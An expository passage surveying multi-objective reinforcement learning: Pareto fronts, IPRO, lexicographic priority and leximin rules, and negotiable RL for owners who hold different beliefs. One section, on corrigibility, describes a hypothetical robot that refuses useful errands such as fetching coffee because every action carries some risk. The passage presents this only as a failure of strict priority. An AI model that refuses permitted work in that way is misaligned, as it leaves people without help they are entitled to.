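The algorithm also has to decide which actions to explore when each has a set of returns. It can compare these sets by hypervolume, the area (or volume) of everything a set dominates above some reference point. Measured from (0, 0), the set of P1, P2 and P3 covers an area of 34. Dropping P2 would lose 9 of this, dropping P3 would lose 6, and dropping P1 would lose 4. Multiplying agent 2's returns by 3 would triple all these areas and leave their order unchanged, but moving the reference point can change the order. Measured from (3, 1), which combines each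 agent's lowest return on the front, the set covers an area of 9, and P1 and P3 add nothing to what P2 covers.

Once someone has picked a vector, the machine has to keep track of what remains of it. If the choice is (50, −14), then after one step the machine looks for an action whose set contains (50, −13), and it repeats this until the task ends. If the algorithm tries every action in every state often enough, it learns the entire front, whatever its shape. Policies that also depend on the time step can dominate those that depend only on the current state, so in long tasks with γ close to 1 the sets held in memory can grow exponentially.

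### Pareto Conditioned Networks

Reymond and colleagues avoid storing sets by training one neural network to carry out every policy on the front. The network takes the current state, the return vector that the machine should still collect, and the number of steps in which to collect it, and outputs a confidence score for each action.

The training data come from the machine's own runs, which are random at first. Suppose a run reaches the treasure worth 8 in twelve steps. Its first action is then a suitable choice when the target is a return of (8, −12) in twelve steps, so the algorithm stores the starting state and that target, labelled with that action. Each later step supplies another example. The network learns to predict the action from the state and the target, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a picture.

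A network trained only on random runs would reproduce them. To get better runs, the algorithm takes one of the undominated returns found so far, raises one entry by a small random amount, and gives the network the result as its new target. If the next run does better than any before it, the algorithm adds it to the data, which raises later targets. The algorithm also discards old runs, starting with those that lie far from the current front or close to many others, so that the data still cover the whole range of trade-offs.

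Reymond and colleagues compared this method with two others on Deep Sea Treasure, and only theirs recovered all ten points. One of the other methods trains a separate policy for each set of weights on the goals, and it found only the two extremes. The number of policies it needs grows exponentially with the number of goals, and in tests on random grids with two to nine goals, they could not run it with more than five.

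The method suits problems without chance events. If the reward depends partly on luck, the method treats a lucky run as an example of how to get a return that no policy could achieve on average.

### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimization

Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Conquer*, present an algorithm that does come with a guarantee. Iterated Pareto Referent Optimization, or IPRO, breaks the search into a series of questions, each asking whether some policy gives every agent more than a certain amount. That amount is the referent. A procedure called a Pareto oracle, which can be an ordinary learning algorithm for a single reward, either returns such a policy or reports that there is none. In the four-policy example the search goes as follows:

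1. Maximize each agent's return separately. This yields P1 and P3 and shows that no policy gives agent 1 more than 10 or agent 2 more than 6. The lowest returns are 3 and 1, so the whole front lies in the box between (3, 1) and (10, 6).
2. Ask for a policy that gives agent 1 more than 3 and agent 2 more than 1. The oracle returns P2. The search can now ignore everything that P2 dominates, and also everything better than P2 for both agents, since the oracle would not have returned P2 if such a policy existed. Two smaller boxes remain, from (6, 1) to (10, 4) and from (3, 4) to (6, 6).
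3. Ask for more than 6 and more than 1. No policy qualifies, so the larger box is empty.
4. Ask for more than 3 and more than 4. Again no policy qualifies, and the front is complete.

The corners of the remaining boxes limit how far any undiscovered point can be from the nearest known one. In the example, the largest possible gap in either agent's return falls from 5 after the first step to 3, then 2, then 0. A user can set a tolerance τ and stop the search once the gap is at most τ.

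This procedure compares the two agents' rewards on a common scale in two places. The first is the oracle's choice between valid answers, such as P2 and P4 in step 2. The oracle divides each agent's gain over the referent by that agent's range and looks mainly at the smallest result, which is 3/7 for P2 and 2/7 for P4. This normalization affects the order in which the search finds points, but not which points lie on the exact front, which requires no interpersonal comparison. The second is the tolerance τ, which can make an approximate front depend on such a comparison. A τ of 2 is 2/7 of agent 1's range but 2/5 of agent 2's, so a search that stops early may overlook larger differences, relative to their ranges, for one agent than for the other.

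Röpke and colleagues measured how far each learned set would have to shift to cover the point it missed by most. On Deep Sea Treasure, the shift was zero for two of IPRO's three versions and for Pareto Conditioned Networks, but averaged 5.2 and 28.6 for two methods based on weighted sums. The weighted-sum methods did better than IPRO on Minecart, a mining task with three goals that was designed to have a front without hollows. They scored 0.42, and the best version of IPRO scored 0.54. On a robot task with four goals, IPRO's best version scored 2.84 and the best other method scored 8.5. IPRO generally needed more training than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time.

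The number of questions IPRO may need to meet its guarantee grows rapidly with the number of agents. If every agent's range is k times the tolerance, the search needs at most k^d − (k − 1)^d questions for d agents. With k = 10, that limit is 19 for two agents, 271 for three and about 6.5 billion for ten.

### How many policies remain

Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* that the original benchmark is quite basic and not always representative of practical problems. Its ten-point front is short enough to read, but fronts can be far longer even with two agents and two actions.

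*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) describes a chain of N decisions, each a choice between Up and Down. This is like handing out N prizes worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each to one of two agents. Every way of handing them out gives agent 1 a different total x, from 0 to 2^N − 1, and agent 2 gets the rest, so the return vectors are (x, 2^N − 1 − x). Agent 1 can gain only what agent 2 loses, so all 2^N vectors are undominated. Ten decisions produce 1,024 of them, and thirty produce more than a billion.

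Maximizing a weighted sum singles out only two policies on this front. If w is below 1, the best policy gives every prize to agent 1, and if w is above 1, it gives them all to agent 2. At w = 1 all the policies tie. These two policies therefore include an optimal one for every weighting, however long the chain is.

One remedy is to keep only a sample of the front. With thirty decisions, one can sort the policies into bands by agent 1's return, with the top of each band at most 10% above the bottom, and keep the policy in each band that is best for agent 2. This leaves at most 220 policies. A discarded policy gives agent 1 at most 10% more than the policy kept from its band, and gives agent 2 no more. The sample does not depend on the agents' units, but it does depend on their zero points, because adding a constant to an agent's rewards changes what counts as 10%. Perny and colleagues cite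 a general bound on the size of such samples, the number of bands raised to the power of the number of agents, but it too becomes useless when there are many agents.

The chain is an extreme case because the two agents' interests are exactly opposed. At the other extreme, the agents rank all policies the same way, and the front contains a single policy. For a natural case in between, suppose there are 1,000 policies and each agent's return from each policy is an independent random draw, with no ties.

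With two agents, we can rank the 1,000 policies from best to worst for agent 1. Only higher-ranked policies can dominate the kth policy, so it is undominated exactly when it is better for agent 2 than all k − 1 policies above it. Each of the first k policies is equally likely to be the best of the k for agent 2, so the kth policy is undominated with probability 1/k. The expected number of undominated policies is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

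The same argument works for more agents. The policy in place k is undominated if none of those before it is better for all the remaining agents. Write E_d(n) for the expected number of undominated policies among n when there are d agents. Among the first k policies, an average of E_{d−1}(k) are undominated for the remaining d − 1 agents, and the one in place k is as likely as any other to be among them. Its chance is E_{d−1}(k)/k, which gives

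E_d(n) = E_{d−1}(1)/1 + E_{d−1}(2)/2 + … + E_{d−1}(n)/n, with E_1(n) = 1.

| Agents | Expected number undominated, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 6 | 270 |
| 8 | 537 |
| 10 | 765 |

If two agents have independent returns, removing dominated policies would leave only about 14 out of a million. With ten such agents, it would remove fewer than a quarter of 1,000 policies. Returns in real problems are rarely independent, so the size of the front should be measured, as researchers have done for transit lines in Xi'an, China.

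### When every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that dominance can fail to remove any policy. They study a single agent that does not know which environment it is in, so the entries of its return vector are its returns in different possible environments, not the returns of different agents.

Hutter showed in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by weighing all computable environments, is Pareto optimal across these environments. He considered Pareto optimality necessary for an agent to be optimal. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments is broad enough.

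No policy dominates another in a class that includes all computable environments. If policies A and B differ, there is some sequence of events after which they take different actions. An environment can reproduce those events and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action, and 0 forever if it does not. A does better than B there, so B does not dominate A. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". An ordinary computer program can simulate it, so the class contains one for every such pair of policies. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the proof for another broad class and concludes that Pareto optimality is not a useful criterion there.

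The theorem does not apply directly to groups, because it relies on an unlimited supply of reward functions, while two owners of a robot have only two. But no policy dominates another if, for every two policies A and B, some agent prefers A and another prefers B. Two agents with exactly opposed interests are enough for this.

An agent facing many environments could choose a policy by weighting the environments, for instance by how probable they are, just as a group could use an exchange rate. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, some permissible set of weights makes it nearly the best, so the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the weights.

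### Teams that learn a front together

So far a single learner has controlled the whole joint policy. Xia and Herrmann tested a method for teams in which each agent acts on what it can see. They used four simulated tasks with two or three agents, such as spreading out to cover landmarks without colliding. The team's two goals were to succeed at the task and to save energy.

Their method trains one joint policy for each of several evenly spaced weightings of the two goals, then discards the dominated policies. During training, the algorithm estimates how much each agent's action helped each goal by comparing it with the other actions that agent could have taken, holding its teammates' actions fixed. Each agent also learns with its own weights, which may differ from the team's. The algorithm adjusts these weights according to how well the team then performs under the team's weighting. One agent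 might therefore concentrate on saving energy while its teammates cover the landmarks.

On the landmark task, the learned front had an average hypervolume of about 1,595, compared with 1,223 when the agents learned separately. A simpler method that used every agent's observations and actions during training reached 1,512, so most of the improvement came from sharing that information. A version that also estimated each agent's contribution, but had no individual weights, reached 1,570. On all four tasks, individual weights added less than 2%, which is not much more than the variation between runs.

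When the weights are evenly spaced, the units used to measure rewards can affect which policies a person gets to choose from. In the four-policy example, if the method gave agent 2 a weight of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 in turn, and agent 1 the remainder, it would find P1 three times and P3 twice, and miss P2. If agent 2's rewards were 1.4 times as large, the same weights would find P2. To pick one of the remaining policies, Xia and Herrmann rely on a stated preference between the goals, which their method does not supply.

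### Who chooses from the front

The usual argument for learning a front is that it allows a well-informed choice. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2021) observes that engineers who set weights in advance are guessing at their effects. For example, doubling the reward for a power plant's output may not double its average output. With the front available, the engineer can look at the outputs directly. Reymond and colleagues add that someone who later changes their mind can pick another policy without new training.

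This is a strong argument when all the entries matter to one person. But when the entries belong to different agents, the person who chooses makes the interpersonal comparison that the algorithm did not make. Choosing P2 over P1 takes 4 units from agent 1 and gives 3 to agent 2. Choosing P2 over P3 takes 2 from agent 2 and gives 3 to agent 1. Someone who makes both choices by a weighted sum in effect sets an exchange rate between the agents' returns, while someone who uses maximin compares the levels of those returns.

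Drawing lots among the policies on the front would avoid comparing the agents' rewards, but the odds would depend on how many similar policies the search had found. If the front also contained ten slight variants of P1, agent 1 would get roughly its favourite outcome in 11 draws out of 13.

A program that chooses one point on the front by itself must also compare the agents' rewards. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) describes agents that try random actions and each broadcast one bit per round to signal whether they are content. An agent is more likely to signal that it is content when its weighted utility is higher, and the probabilities are set so that all the agents are most likely to signal this together when the weighted sum of their utilities is highest. The agents then settle on the joint action with the highest weighted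 sum. This joint action is Pareto optimal, but so are others, and the weights determine which one the agents choose. In the simulations with ten agents, all the weights are 1.

The front is still useful despite that reply. It is easier to judge whether agent 1 should give up 4 units so that agent 2 can gain 3 than to name an exchange rate in the abstract, and agents who disagree about the choice can see what they would lose under each option. But the front records only average returns, and a chooser may care about more than averages. Suppose one policy always gives each of two agents 5, and another tosses a fair coin to decide which agent gets 10 and which gets nothing. Both appear on the front as the same point, (5, 5). *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) describes the front as suited to certain decision-makers and develops other solution sets, some of which compare whole distributions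 of returns.

The defence also holds only if someone can compare the options on the list. Three policies or ten treasures are easy to compare. With ten agents whose interests are unrelated, the chooser would have to compare about 765 of the original 1,000 policies, each with ten returns.

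## Priority orders among agents and among goals

A machine can pick one policy from a Pareto front without comparing the agents' rewards if someone ranks the agents in advance. It finds the policies that are best for the top agent, keeps those among them that are best for the next agent, and continues down the list. Such a rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters match. The name covers three rules that need different information. Serial dictatorship ranks the agents, goal priority ranks the goals, and leximin puts whoever is worst off first.

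### Serial dictatorship

*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) defines serial dictatorship for any number of agents. The rule puts the agents in order and ranks policy A above policy B if the first agent who is not indifferent between them prefers A. This ranking is complete and transitive. The top policy is always Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would rank higher. The rule uses only how each agent ranks the policies, so rescaling an agent's rewards does not change the result.

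In the four-policy example, the machine chooses P1 if agent 1 comes first and P3 if agent 2 comes first. Neither order leads to P2, although it is each agent's second choice.

Later agents do better when a group divides separate items than when it chooses a single joint policy. If each agent takes one item in turn, the second agent still gets the best of what is left, and every Pareto-optimal division results from some order. With a joint policy, all the agents share the same choice, so once agent 1 has picked its favourite, agent 2 has nothing left to choose.

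*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys rules for ranking social options and describes serial dictatorship as hardly more appealing than a ranking that ignores the agents altogether. It also explains why serial dictatorship is hard to avoid. Under Arrow's other conditions, a complete ranking without comparisons between agents makes one agent a dictator, but this leaves open what happens when the dictator is indifferent. Applying the same argument to those cases produces a second dictator, then a third, and so on. Ten agents can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and someone has to choose one order without using the agents' returns.

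An advantage of a priority order is that the agents have no reason to lie about their preferences. Agent 1 gets its favourite policy by reporting it truthfully, and agent 2's report affects only the choice among policies tied as agent 1's favourite. *Constrained Serial Dictatorships can be Fair* (2023) cites a stronger result for dividing items among agents with strict preferences over bundles. Serial dictatorships are the only procedures that make lying pointless, always give a Pareto-optimal division, treat all items alike, and prevent an agent from changing what others get without changing its own share.

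Drawing the order at random treats the agents equally, but it can leave both worse off than they need to be. In the four-policy example, a random order selects P1 or P3 with equal probability, so the agents' expected returns are 6.5 and 3.5. A lottery that follows P1 with probability 1/7 and P2 otherwise would give them about 6.57 and 3.57.

A similar loss can occur when agents only approve or disapprove of options. In an example from Echenique and colleagues, agent 1 approves of options a and c, agent 2 of b and d, agent 3 of a and d, agent 4 of a alone, and agent 5 of b and c. A random priority order selects c and d with probability 1/6 each. Choosing a instead of c, and b instead of d, whenever those options would have been selected raises agent 4's chance of an option it approves of from 14/30 to 19/30 and leaves the other four agents' chances unchanged.

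### Slack

Engineers often soften a priority order with slack, the amount of return the top agent must be willing to give up. Suppose agent 1 comes first, its best return is 10, and the slack is 5. P1, P2 and P4 qualify because each gives agent 1 at least 5, and agent 2 picks P2 from among them. With a slack below 4, the machine would choose P1, and with a slack of 7 or more, it would choose P3.

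When agent 2 ranks first, a slack of at least 2 but less than 5 leads to P2. A slack of 5 allows all four policies, so agent 1 gets its favourite, P1, and agent 2 gets its worst return despite ranking higher.

These amounts are in the top agent's own units. If agent 1's rewards were ten times as large, P1 would give it 100 and P2 would give it 60, so a slack of 5 would admit only P1. Multiplying agent 2's rewards by ten would change nothing. Unlike an exchange rate, slack limits what agent 1 can lose regardless of how much agent 2 gains. With the original rewards, the machine would give up P1 even if agent 2 gained only a thousandth of a unit.

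Slack also undoes some advantages of strict priority. Agent 1 now has a reason to exaggerate its returns, because larger numbers leave fewer policies within the slack. The choice between P2 and P3 also depends on whether P1 is available. Without P1, agent 1's best return is 6, so a slack of 5 admits P3, and agent 2 picks it. Comparing the policies in pairs instead produces a cycle. If agent 2 decides whenever agent 1's returns differ by at most 5, the group prefers P2 to P1, P3 to P2, and P1 to P3.

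Stating the slack in ranks would make it independent of units, but it would still depend on which policies are available. Suppose there are 1,000 policies and the two agents' returns are independent random draws. Under strict priority, agent 1 gets its favourite, and agent 2 gets a policy that is on average in the middle of its own ranking. If agent 2 can choose among agent 1's ten favourites, it gets a policy it prefers to about 91% of the others, on average, while agent 1 gets its fifth or sixth choice on average. A small concession by agent 1 can therefore help agent 2 a lot when their interests are unrelated, but it would help much less if their interests were opposed.

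In long tasks, it matters whether the slack applies to the whole run or to each decision. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes a planning algorithm that computes the best achievable value of the top objective in every situation. It keeps only the actions within a tolerance of that value, then uses the next objective to choose among them. When the top objective is a total over many steps, small losses can add up, so if each of ten decisions can reduce agent 1's total by half a unit, the whole run can reduce it by 5.

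### Leximin

Leximin gives priority to whichever agent is worst off under each policy, instead of to a named agent. d'Aspremont and Gevers define it as serial dictatorship applied to each policy's returns, sorted from lowest to highest. It compares policies by their lowest returns and breaks ties by the next-lowest. The sorted returns are (1, 10) for P1, (4, 6) for P2, (3, 6) for P3 and (3, 5) for P4, so leximin ranks the policies P2, P3, P4, P1. Maximin also ranks P2 first but leaves P3 and P4 tied.

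Like maximin, leximin requires comparable reward levels. If agent 2's rewards were ten times as large, the plain sum would choose P3, agent 2's favourite, but leximin would choose P1 because agent 2 would appear well off.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which studies prediction models that affect several groups, points out that leximin can compare either the groups' utilities or their relative improvements, depending on the idea of fairness behind it.

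Critics usually object that leximin gives even the smallest gain for the worst-off absolute priority over large losses for everyone else. It would rank a policy that gave both agents 4.01 above P2, though agent 1 would lose almost two units and agent 2 would gain only a hundredth of one. Serial dictatorship is just as extreme, but it always favours the same agent.

### A disaster that no reward can outweigh

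When one person sets several goals, a priority order among them doesn't have to put anyone above anyone else. Safety is the most common top goal. Engineers often write it into a single reward as a penalty for disasters, but if the penalty is finite, the agent will still accept some risk of disaster for a higher return. Suppose the penalty is a million units. An agent that can get a return of 10 instead of 6 will accept up to about a 4 in a million chance of disaster. Raising the penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept but never brings it to zero.

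*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies when no single reward can represent a set of preferences. Its Safety First axiom holds that any chance of a particular unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. Suppose gambles p and q are both safe and p is better. Adding even a tiny risk of the unsafe outcome to p makes it worse than q, so no level of risk makes the two equal.

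This violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for ranking gambles by the expected value of a single number. Continuity requires that if q lies between p and r, some gamble on p and r is exactly as good as q. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that lists of numbers, compared lexicographically, can still represent preferences that meet the other conditions.

Under Safety First, and with continuity among safe gambles, an agent can rank gambles by the probability of avoiding disaster and break ties by expected reward, with disaster counted as zero. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to decisions over time by assuming that past events do not affect preferences about what comes next, except that some events end the run. In their formula, each step's reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the run is safe.

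They also prove that, with discounting and finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal from every starting state, uses no randomness, and depends only on the current state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Such a policy may not exist when engineers instead maximize reward subject to a limit on expected risk. If the limit is 5% and the only actions are a safe one and a more rewarding one with a 10% risk, the best policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts.

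Shakerinava and colleagues note that priority orders suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such objectives may be less common in practice. They add that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. In the four-policy example, any exchange rate w between 0 and 2/3 gives the same ranking of policies as strict priority for agent 1.

### Training by projected gradients

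Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, train a neural network to follow a priority order among goals. For each goal i, the gradient g_i is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that goal's return fastest. A small step in direction d raises the return if the product g_i · d is positive and lowers it if the product is negative. Each update has four steps:

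1. Run the current policy and estimate the gradient for every goal.
2. Draw a number N at random, from 1 to the number of goals, and ignore all goals ranked below N for this update.
3. Find the direction d closest to g_N for which g_i · d is at least zero for every goal from 1 to N.
4. If d is zero, reduce N by one and return to step 3. Otherwise, change the parameters slightly in direction d.

Suppose the network has two parameters, with g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−1, 1). Following g_2 would harm goal 1, so the update follows the closest permitted direction, (0, 1), which helps goal 2 and leaves goal 1 unchanged. If g_2 were (−1, 0), every step that helped goal 2 would harm goal 1, so the update would follow g_1 instead.

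Multiplying one goal's rewards by 3 does not change which directions step 3 permits. The method could therefore rank agents as well as goals without comparing their rewards. The method also allows slack, which would depend on the units of reward, but Qiu and colleagues set the slack to zero by default.

The algorithm finds d by repeatedly adjusting a direction to satisfy one condition after another. With three goals, this took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver. The advantage disappeared at about 100 goals.

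In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a target behind it, in that order of priority. The table shows average returns over ten runs of a million training steps each. LPA and LPPO are earlier lexicographic methods. A score of 0 for the obstacle means the agent avoided it.

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
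| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |
| LPPG-RL without the random N | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |

The other methods scored higher on the target because their agents went through the obstacle. With a second target, only LPPG-RL completed all four goals. It scored 587 on the higher-priority target and 459 on the other. When Qiu and colleagues swapped the priorities, it scored 591 and 426. Without the random N, the agent did better on the lower-priority target in both cases. Early in training it had seen too little of the map to estimate the gradients well, and it kept gathering experience near the wrong target.

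A strictly lexicographic comparison would rank LPPG-RL last in the table, because its score of 98 is below 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to random exploration and count the goal as complete. This reading is sensible, but it relies on slack, a tolerance for small shortfalls on a higher-priority goal.

The same thing happened with a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay upright, move forward and save energy. LPPG-RL scored 108 for moving forward, compared with 62 for ordinary training on a weighted sum, and used less energy. But it scored 543 for staying upright, its top priority, compared with 571 for ordinary training. These scores are averages over only five runs, and the difference in staying upright is smaller than the variation between runs.

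*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Several specialist models each help correct a student model on particular objectives. For each answer the student writes, the method picks the specialist for the highest-priority objective on which the answer falls short. It then adjusts that specialist's correction wherever the correction opposes that of a higher-priority specialist.

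### Routes for a team of robots

A priority order can also make planning much faster, because the planner doesn't have to find the whole Pareto front. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2025) plans routes for robots that must not collide. A warehouse might rank human safety above delivery time, and delivery time above energy use.

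The algorithm first finds the lexicographically best route for each robot on its own. If two robots would collide, it creates two versions of the plan, one that forbids the first robot from being at that place at that time and one that forbids the second. It replans the affected robot's route in each version and always continues with the version whose total costs are lexicographically lowest. The first plan it reaches this way without a collision is optimal.

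Rustagi and colleagues tested the new algorithm on ten standard maps against five versions of earlier algorithms that search for policies on the Pareto front. With three goals and a two-minute limit, it solved some problems with 35 robots, while the others solved none with more than 25. With four goals, no other algorithm solved any problem. With a five-minute limit, the new algorithm solved problems with up to ten goals. On a set of three-goal problems that every algorithm solved, all of them found the same total costs once the researchers applied the priority order to the earlier algorithms' results.

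The method doesn't rank the robots, though. For each goal, it adds up the robots' results, so it treats a minute of delay as equally important for each robot. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and either robot A waits for one minute or robot B takes a three-minute detour. If the plans are otherwise equal, the algorithm makes A wait. A single owner who wants the lowest total delay would agree. If the robots have different owners, this choice relies on an interpersonal comparison, and serial dictatorship with A first would send B on the detour.

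### Ties and safety rules

The main objection to strict priority is that lower-ranked agents matter only in ties. Exact ties are rare when returns can take any value, so with ten agents, the nine below the top have almost no effect on the choice. Lower-ranked goals have just as little effect if the top goal can always be improved a little more.

But many policies can satisfy some safety rules completely. On Qiu and colleagues' map, every route around the obstacle scores 0 for avoiding it, so the agent can look for the fastest one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses ties similarly to design a corrigible AI assistant, one that lets people correct it. The design ranks obeying commands and keeping the off switch within reach above being useful at a task. An assistant either keeps the switch within reach or does not, so many ways of doing the task can score equally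 well on that goal. The design combines its goals in a weighted sum, but the scores are bounded, so large enough gaps between the weights prevent any task from outweighing the safety goals. The paper proves that, for a single decision, such an assistant waits for instructions and protects the switch even where an ordinary reward-maximizer would not. It also shows that an assistant can be corrigible without being beneficial overall.

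*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise favours strict priority for an instruction to shut down, but it describes a case in which strict priority fails. A robot that must never kill anyone may refuse to drive to get coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. If every available action carries a slightly different risk, the robot has to choose the safest one, even if it is useless.

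One remedy is to treat all options with a risk below some threshold, such as one in a million per trip, as equally safe. This is another use of slack, and choosing the threshold means deciding how much risk a useful trip is worth.

Strict priority therefore makes most sense for rules that a machine can fully satisfy in many ways, such as keeping an off switch within reach. This reasoning gives only weak support for ranking agents, because most agents can always gain from a higher return. Agent 1 has no reason to settle for a return of 6 when it could have 10, and anyone else who decides that 6 is enough is setting the slack.

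## One machine with two owners who hold different beliefs

The agents in the earlier examples disagree about which results they prefer, but agree about which results a policy would bring. Two owners of one machine, such as a couple who share a household robot or two countries that build an AI system together, may disagree about both. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, studied what policy such owners should agree on. He proved that a Pareto-optimal machine must give more weight over time to the owner whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

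### What the owners agree on

The machine repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. Each owner models this process as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process whose states the machine observes only through imperfect signals. The two models have the same actions and observations but may assign different probabilities and returns.

Before anyone switches the machine on, each owner uses its own beliefs to work out its expected return from every policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it on these estimates. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch gave a practical reason for requiring Pareto optimality. If the policy could be better for one owner without being worse for the other, the first owner might needlessly reject it and buy a separate machine.

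Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they started with the same beliefs and their current opinions are common knowledge. Critch told Filan that identical starting beliefs are extremely unrealistic, because people differ in their genes and cultures long before they meet.

### Why the weights shift

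If the machine can choose between whole policies by lottery at the start, the front has no hollows, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. Here U₁ is owner 1's return and E₁ is its expected value under owner 1's beliefs.

Suppose the machine makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a. Owner 1's expected return is an average over the possible observations, each counted by the probability P₁(o) that owner 1 gives it. The weighted sum is therefore the total, over all observations, of

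w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a]

The machine can pick a different action for each observation, so it gets the highest total by maximizing this expression separately for each observation. After observing o, it should weight the owners by w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o) instead of w₁ and w₂. In longer tasks, the same argument works backwards from the last step. At every step, the machine multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to the latest observation, given what had happened before it. It still uses each owner's beliefs to predict that owner's return.

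The result is a bet, because an owner who thinks an observation unlikely expects to lose little by giving up influence over what happens after it, and can ask for more influence elsewhere in exchange. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base any important decision on the answer, but whoever holds the money has to find it out to settle the bet.

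### A cake and a signal

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a return of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot and a 10% chance of looking green, and Bob thinks the reverse. The colour does not affect these returns.

The weights start equal and become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour if the cake looks red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. If the cake looks green, the robot gives it all to Bob. Before seeing the colour, Alice and Bob each expect a return of 27. A robot with fixed equal weights would split the cake and give each of them 20, so both prefer the shifting weights.

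No other fixed weights would give both owners 27. If Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, Bob always gets the cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3 the robot always splits it, and above 2/3 Alice always gets it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two divisions tie. The robot could let the colour decide between them, but one owner would still expect at most 20. Even with shifting weights, the owners would not have to gamble if half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, because the robot would split it whatever its colour.

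We can add a similar signal to the four-policy example. Suppose the machine will see either X or Y before it chooses a policy, and that this signal does not affect any returns. Suppose also that owner 1 gives X a probability of 0.9, while owner 2 gives it 0.1.

| Rule | Owner 1 expects | Owner 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always P1 (w fixed at 1) | 10 | 1 |
| Always P2 (w fixed at 1.4) | 6 | 4 |
| Always P3 (w fixed at 3) | 3 | 6 |
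| P1 after X, P3 after Y | 9.3 | 5.5 |

Both owners expect more from the last rule than from P2, which had been the only compromise on the front. If the exchange rate starts at w, it becomes w/9 after X and 9w after Y. P1 has the highest sum when the rate is below 4/3, and P3 does when it is above 3/2, so the last rule is optimal for every w between 1/6 and 12. The disagreement about facts makes the choice of w much less important here.

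Shifting weights do not benefit both owners in every comparison. Owner 1 would prefer a machine that always follows P1, which is what fixed equal weights produce with these returns. That policy is still Pareto optimal, and a starting rate of 1/10 would select it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for fixed weights comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that if all individuals and a social planner rank gambles by expected utility, and the planner respects unanimous preferences, then the planner must maximize a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities (*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, 2026). This does not contradict Sen's impossibility result, because the theorem covers only one set of preferences at a time. The weights can therefore change whenever an agent's scale does, and the theorem does not determine what they should be.

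Harsanyi's setting also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each gamble. When the owners have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal. Multiplying both weights by the same number changes nothing, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case of Critch's.

When the owners' beliefs differ, the machine can still correctly maximize w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] with constant weights, as long as the owners calculate the expectations before it observes anything. Applying the same weights to the updated expectations after an observation is a mistake. It leaves out how likely each owner thought the observation was, and so rules out bets that both owners wanted to make.

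### The frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple machine of this kind by combining the owners' two models into one. They imagined a hidden coin toss before the task starts. With probability w₁ the coin selects owner 1, so the world works as owner 1 believes and only owner 1's return counts. Otherwise it selects owner 2, and the same is true of owner 2. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how it landed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the coin selected owner 1 is proportional to w₁ times the probability that owner 1 gave to the observations. These chances are the shifting weights. Because the combined model is a single POMDP, any method that solves POMDPs can also find a Pareto-optimal policy for the two owners.

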